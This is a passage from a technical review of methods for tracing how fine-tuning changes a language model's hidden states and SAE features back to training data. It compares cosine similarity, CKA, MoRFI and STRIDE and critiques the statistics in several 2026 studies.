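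SAE features can also help when influence on one concept may spill over to another. If two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.8, an example that moves the hidden state by 1 along the first also raises its projection onto the second by 0.8. *Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) reports that 98.67% of pairs of SAE features were nearly uncorrelated in a small language model, compared with 2.0% of pairs of ordinary activations. Part of this difference is expected, because features that are rarely active are rarely active together.

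Yu and colleagues divide a training example's influence on a prediction among these features, holding all the weights below the SAE fixed. The calculation can therefore show which features of the example matter to the later layers, but not which examples formed the features. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss changes in the representation.

To test directly whether certain examples shaped a representation, one can remove them, fine-tune again from the same starting weights and fit a new probe. If the new direction and projections match the original ones, the examples were not necessary, however high their scores. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) examined how removing examples affects concepts in hidden layers and found no small subset that was critical to learning a concept. If the same is true of fine-tuning, the top-ranked examples may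 strengthen a concept that the model would have learned from the rest of the data anyway.

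## Comparing hidden states before and after fine-tuning

Comparing hidden states avoids the approximations behind influence estimates. Running the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning gives the exact shift at any layer, even if the weights moved far or training did not converge.

The comparison also takes little computation. A thousand texts need two thousand forward passes and no gradients, regardless of the size of the training set. With 200 tokens per text and 4,096 activations per token, one layer's hidden states from both models take up about 3.3 gigabytes. Both models must read the same tokens, because if each reads its own answer, the comparison mixes changes in the network with changes in the text.

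It is harder to summarise millions of differences without losing the important ones, and harder still to link them to particular training examples.

### What each measure leaves out

Suppose a layer has three activations, and fine-tuning changes the hidden states for two texts as follows.

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) |
| B | (10, −1, 0) | (10, 0, −1) |

The first activation is the same for both texts. The second distinguishes them before fine-tuning, and the third does so afterwards.

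Cosine similarity, the most common measure, depends only on the angle between the old and new hidden states, so it ignores any change in length. For each text here it is 100/101, or about 0.99, because the large first activation outweighs the difference between the two states, which makes them look almost unchanged.

Projecting the hidden states onto the second axis shows the gap between the two texts falling from 2 to 0, but misses the new gap along the third axis. Comparing the activations one at a time would find both changes in this example. In a very wide network, though, a shift along a direction can be spread across so many units that the change in each is too small to notice.

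Other measures compare the relationships among hidden states for many inputs. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each model's average hidden state, then computes the inner product of every pair of hidden states. If $K$ contains these products before fine-tuning and $L$ contains them afterwards,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

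In the example, $K$ and $L$ are identical, so CKA is 1. CKA ignores any rotation or uniform rescaling of the hidden states. This is sensible when comparing two networks trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned model starts with the pre-trained model's units, so a rotation is a real change in what the next layer receives.

Comparing SAE features gives a fourth result. Suppose the SAE has one feature that is active when the second activation exceeds 0.5 and another that is active when the third does. For text A, fine-tuning switches the first feature off and the second on, so the cosine similarity between the old and new feature vectors is 0. SAE features are useful because people can often interpret them, but the thresholds distort the size of a change. A tiny drop across a threshold switches a feature off, while a larger change that stays below the threshold has no effect. An SAE trained on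 the original model may also lack a feature for a direction that became meaningful only during fine-tuning.

### Hidden states and SAE features in Gemma

The gap between these measures can be large in a real model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, separately on four tasks. The table gives the average cosine similarity between representations before and after fine-tuning, at an early and a late layer of the 26-layer model. The SAE has 262,144 features and stayed fixed throughout.

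| Task (training examples) | Layer 7, hidden state | Layer 7, SAE | Layer 22, hidden state | Layer 22, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, entailment (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K, school maths (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak, safety (2,000) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling (50) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning leaves the raw hidden states largely undisturbed while substantially changing the SAE features. But a cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so a hidden state whose length stayed the same would have shifted by 28% of that length. Part of the contrast also comes from the SAE itself, which subtracts a constant vector from the hidden state and sets weak features to zero, both of which can lower the similarity. The study has no baseline that moves the original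 hidden states by the same distance in random directions, which would show how much of the drop in feature similarity to 0.557 is specific to fine-tuning.

To find out which features changed, Chopra collected the shifts in hidden states across many tokens, subtracted their average and extracted the main directions of what remained. The leading direction accounted for 68–89% of the variation at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17–33% at layer 22, where the changes were more varied. Subtracting the average removes any shift that is the same for every token, so this analysis would have missed the change if fine-tuning had moved every hidden state by the same amount along a concept direction.

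The next step was to nudge the original model's hidden states along these directions and record which SAE features switched on or off. The recorded changes are therefore responses to artificial nudges, not differences observed between the two models. At layer 22, features related to program code made up four of the ten features selected for the entailment task (40%) and five of the twenty selected for school maths (25%). Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task, which may be right, but the counts are small.

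The counts are small because the analysis keeps ten features for each direction whose nudge has an unusually large effect. This also undermines the claim that safety training mainly affects early layers. That claim is based on finding 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but these totals only mean that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table above, safety training changed the SAE features much more at layer 22, just as the other tasks did.

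### When geometry and function change separately

A change in hidden states affects the model's behaviour only if later layers respond to it. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, found a case in which the distances and angles among hidden states gave no information about how later layers would respond.

In one experiment, OLMo-1B, an open language model, learned to label 32 invented objects "red" or "blue", then began training on a second set of labels. A single update on the second set cut accuracy on the original labels from 100% to 50%. A rotation was then fitted on 16 of the objects to bring the first layer's new hidden states as close as possible to the old ones. Applying this rotation to the hidden states for the other 16 objects, with the weights unchanged, restored accuracy on those objects to 100% and removed 92% of the increase in loss.

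A rotation preserves every distance and angle among the hidden states, so CKA would be the same with or without it. The distance to the original hidden states would also have been misleading, because on the 16 test objects the rotated hidden states were slightly further from the originals than the unrotated ones (a mean squared distance of 0.00624 compared with 0.00603). Random rotations through the same angles had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on the particular directions of the rotation. The rotation that produced the recovery raised the loss from 0.086 to 0.136 when applied to the model as it was before the update.

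This was the best result from a few updates that Ruscio and colleagues selected. For the same update, fitted rotations at two other layers left accuracy at 50%. For another update, the rotation at one layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 94%. In Pythia-410M, fitted rotations changed the loss by less than 0.003 at every site tested. The experiment shows that geometry and function can change independently, but not how often they do.

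A model's output can also change while its hidden states stay the same. In the three-weight network from the section on TRAK and EK-FAC, raising the last weight changed the output but neither hidden state. A comparison of hidden states therefore needs a functional test, such as copying the fine-tuned model's hidden state into the original model and checking whether the output changes as it did after fine-tuning.

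### Varying the share of unknown facts

A before-and-after comparison can link a change to the fine-tuning run, but not to any particular property of the data. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) addressed this by varying the data systematically and tracking which SAE features changed with it. The paper studied why models answer familiar questions less accurately after fine-tuning on facts they did not already know.

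The researchers first tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to classify facts as known or unknown for each model. They then built seven equally large training sets per model, in which 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the facts were unknown. They trained each model on each of its sets for five different lengths of time, making 35 runs per model, plus some shorter runs that stopped early. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and longer training made the drop larger.

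Dimakopoulos and colleagues ran the same questions through all the fine-tuned models and recorded the SAE features at the middle layer. They looked for features whose average activation rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and kept only the features that ranked among the most changed in every resample. This left between 160 and 713 rising features and a similar range of falling ones. Each group made up at most 2.2% of the SAE's features.

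The resampling makes it unlikely that a few odd questions produced the trends. It can't rule out chance differences between the training runs, because every resample uses the same fine-tuned models. As a separate check, the researchers steered the model trained only on unknown facts by adding or subtracting one feature's direction in its hidden states. The table gives percentage accuracies for the most effective feature in each model.

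| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Unknown facts, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 17.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 15.7 | 21.9 |

Steering with features that showed no trend mostly lowered accuracy. The model trained on known facts could also recall 72–87% of the facts recovered by steering with the best features. The gains were nearly as large on new questions. Fine-tuning had evidently made some facts harder to retrieve without removing them from the weights.

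It is less clear that the changes in these features caused the forgetting. The best feature in Llama became less active as the share of unknown facts rose, yet lowering it further improved recall more than raising it did. The most effective steering also pushed features well past their values in the model trained on known facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues accept that steering shows the features can affect recall but does not establish that they caused the forgetting.

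The experiment also tested a simpler method, which ranked features by how much they differed between models trained only on known facts and those trained only on unknown facts. This ranking shared only 18–41% of its selections with MoRFI. Most of the top features that only the simpler method chose did not improve accuracy when steered, so the size of a feature's change did not reliably predict whether steering it would help.

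Because the researchers set the share of unknown facts themselves, a steady trend is much better evidence that the data changed a feature than a single comparison. Still, unknown facts are harder to fit than known ones and may change the weights more. Many of the same features also tracked the number of training epochs, so some may reflect the amount of learning more than the novelty of the facts. The design also measures only the effect of the whole mixture, so it can't identify which unknown facts had the largest effect.

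### Why recording every step does not isolate an example

When a model is trained with Adam, recording hidden states after every update does not get us from whole datasets to single examples, because each change cannot be attributed to the latest batch alone. Adam updates the weights using a running average of gradients from the current and earlier batches. At the usual setting, the current batch contributes only a tenth of the average, and batches at least five updates old contribute 59%.

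Ruscio and colleagues measured how stored gradients affect earlier learning. They trained three small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then the topic of news articles. They split every update in the second stage into a part from the current batch and a part from stored gradients, and used a first-order approximation to estimate how each part affected the probability of the old answers. In all 13 runs they analysed this way, the stored gradients lowered that probability overall, while the current gradients raised it. The reduction came mainly from gradients at least five updates old.

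Attributing each update to its own batch would therefore have identified batches as the cause of changes to the old answers when, on balance, they were helping to preserve them. The measurements concern outputs, but hidden states depend on the same weight updates, so the same mistake could occur there. Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, one example at a time, would avoid this mistake, although an example's effect would still depend on what the model had learned before.

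### STRIDE: from subsets to single examples

A more promising approach is to compare many overlapping subsets of the training data. The datamodels method from the section on TRAK does this by retraining thousands of times. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, replace the retraining with small corrections to one fixed model:

1. Assign each training example at random to a few of $K$ overlapping subsets.
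2. For each subset $k$, learn a matrix $a_k$ that turns the model's hidden state into a change in its logits. If $o(x)$ are the original logits, the new ones are $o(x) + B(h(x))\,a_k$, where $B$ is a small network that all the subsets share. The correction should improve predictions on the subset's examples and leave other predictions alone.
3. Apply each correction to a test text and record the drop in loss, $y_k$.
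4. Find a score $w_i$ for each training example by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Mw\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $M_{ki}$ is 1 if example $i$ is in subset $k$ and 0 otherwise.

There are far more examples than subsets, so many sets of scores fit the results equally well. The penalty favours solutions in which most scores are zero. With seven examples, the three subsets might be {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 3, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. If the first correction has no effect and the other two each lower the loss by 0.2, the method gives example 6 a score of 0.2, because it is in both of those subsets and not in the first. Examples 2 and 4, with an effect of 0.2 each, would produce the same results, so if they were the real cause, the method would wrongly attribute the effect to example 6.

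In the main tests, Dagli and colleagues pre-trained models of up to 1.38 billion weights and compared predictions with the results of training on 256 subsets of the data. For the largest model, STRIDE's linear datamodeling score was 0.167, compared with 0.114 for LoGRA, an influence method that compresses gradients. STRIDE took 9.9 hours for 500 test texts, while LoGRA would have taken about 52, estimated from its speed on part of the data. About nine of STRIDE's hours were spent learning the corrections, which can be reused for more test texts. STRIDE does have an advantage, but a rank correlation of 0.167 is weak, and the scores varied a lot from one text to another.

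The table gives the linear datamodeling scores for Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned on four instruction datasets. AirRep compares texts using an encoder trained for data attribution.

| Dataset | STRIDE | LoGRA | Best gradient-based method | AirRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.243 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.226 |
| Tulu | 0.161 | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.151 |
| FLAN | 0.193 | 0.133 | 0.197 | 0.211 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.400 | 0.248 | 0.259 | 0.461 |

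STRIDE beat LoGRA on every dataset and had the best score on two. The SafeRLHF scores are imprecise because they depend on only five subsets. The comparison also leaves out EK-FAC.

Other tests were less favourable to STRIDE. In one test, with copies of maths problems planted in the fine-tuning data, LoGRA gave 62% of the copies scores extreme enough to identify them, while STRIDE did so for only 33%. Using both methods raised the total to 74%, so STRIDE found some copies that LoGRA missed.

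Another test compared how much a text's log-probability rose after one training step on the examples that STRIDE ranked highest for it and after one step on random examples. The random examples raised it slightly more in 10 of 12 comparisons. Dagli and colleagues describe these negative differences as a success, which contradicts their definition of the score unless they printed it with the wrong sign.

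Fine-tuning also fits the sparsity assumption less well than pre-training does. By a standard result, the number of subsets needed to recover $k$ influential examples out of $n$ is roughly proportional to $k \ln(n/k)$. For 50 examples out of 11.4 million, this gives 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000. In fine-tuning on Alpaca, however, the typical solution had non-zero scores for 16,732 of the 51,760 examples. The same formula gives about 19,000 subsets for that many, so the guarantee offers little support for those scores.

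STRIDE's main limitation for tracing internal representations is that it explains changes in loss rather than changes in the representations. Its corrections take the hidden state as input and alter the logits without changing the hidden state. Dagli and colleagues present the method as grounded in retraining, but it learns the corrections without using any retrained models. This is possible because the training text provides the correct next tokens. Since the text doesn't provide correct hidden states, extending the method to an SAE feature would probably require learning from retrained models.

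### Which examples changed this feature?

The table compares ways of answering this question for a feature or concept direction that fine-tuning has changed.

| Method | What it requires | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Both sets of weights | Two forward passes per text | Gives one total for the whole run |
| MoRFI | A property of the data to vary | 35 training runs per model | Credits the mixture, not its examples |
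| Concept Influence | A direction and the trained weights | One gradient per training example, plus the curvature | Can miss examples that the model now fits well |
| STRIDE | Hidden states and logits for the training data | Learning a correction for every subset | Explains the loss, not the feature |
| Retraining on random subsets | Control over training | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Noise between runs can hide small effects |

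Only Concept Influence and retraining on random subsets give each example a score for the feature itself. Concept Influence takes much less computation, but because it starts from the finished model, it can miss examples that shaped the feature early in training.

Retraining on random subsets avoids this problem. Each run starts from the pre-trained weights, and the researcher measures the feature directly in the resulting model. STRIDE's sparse regression could reduce the number of runs. If $k = 40$ of the $n = 5{,}000$ examples matter, $k \ln(n/k)$ gives about 190 runs, which would take about 32 hours at ten minutes each. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores random variation between runs and assumes that the examples' effects are additive, which can be false when some examples are near-duplicates.

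Even in LQF, an example's share of a shift differs from the effect of removing that example, so influence scores can add up to less than the measured shift without being wrong.

Comparing hidden states directly is still the right first step, because it shows whether there is a change to explain. Fine-tuning twice on the same data with different random seeds shows how much the feature varies by chance. If fine-tuning shifts the feature no more than that, ranking the training examples by influence would mostly be fitting noise.
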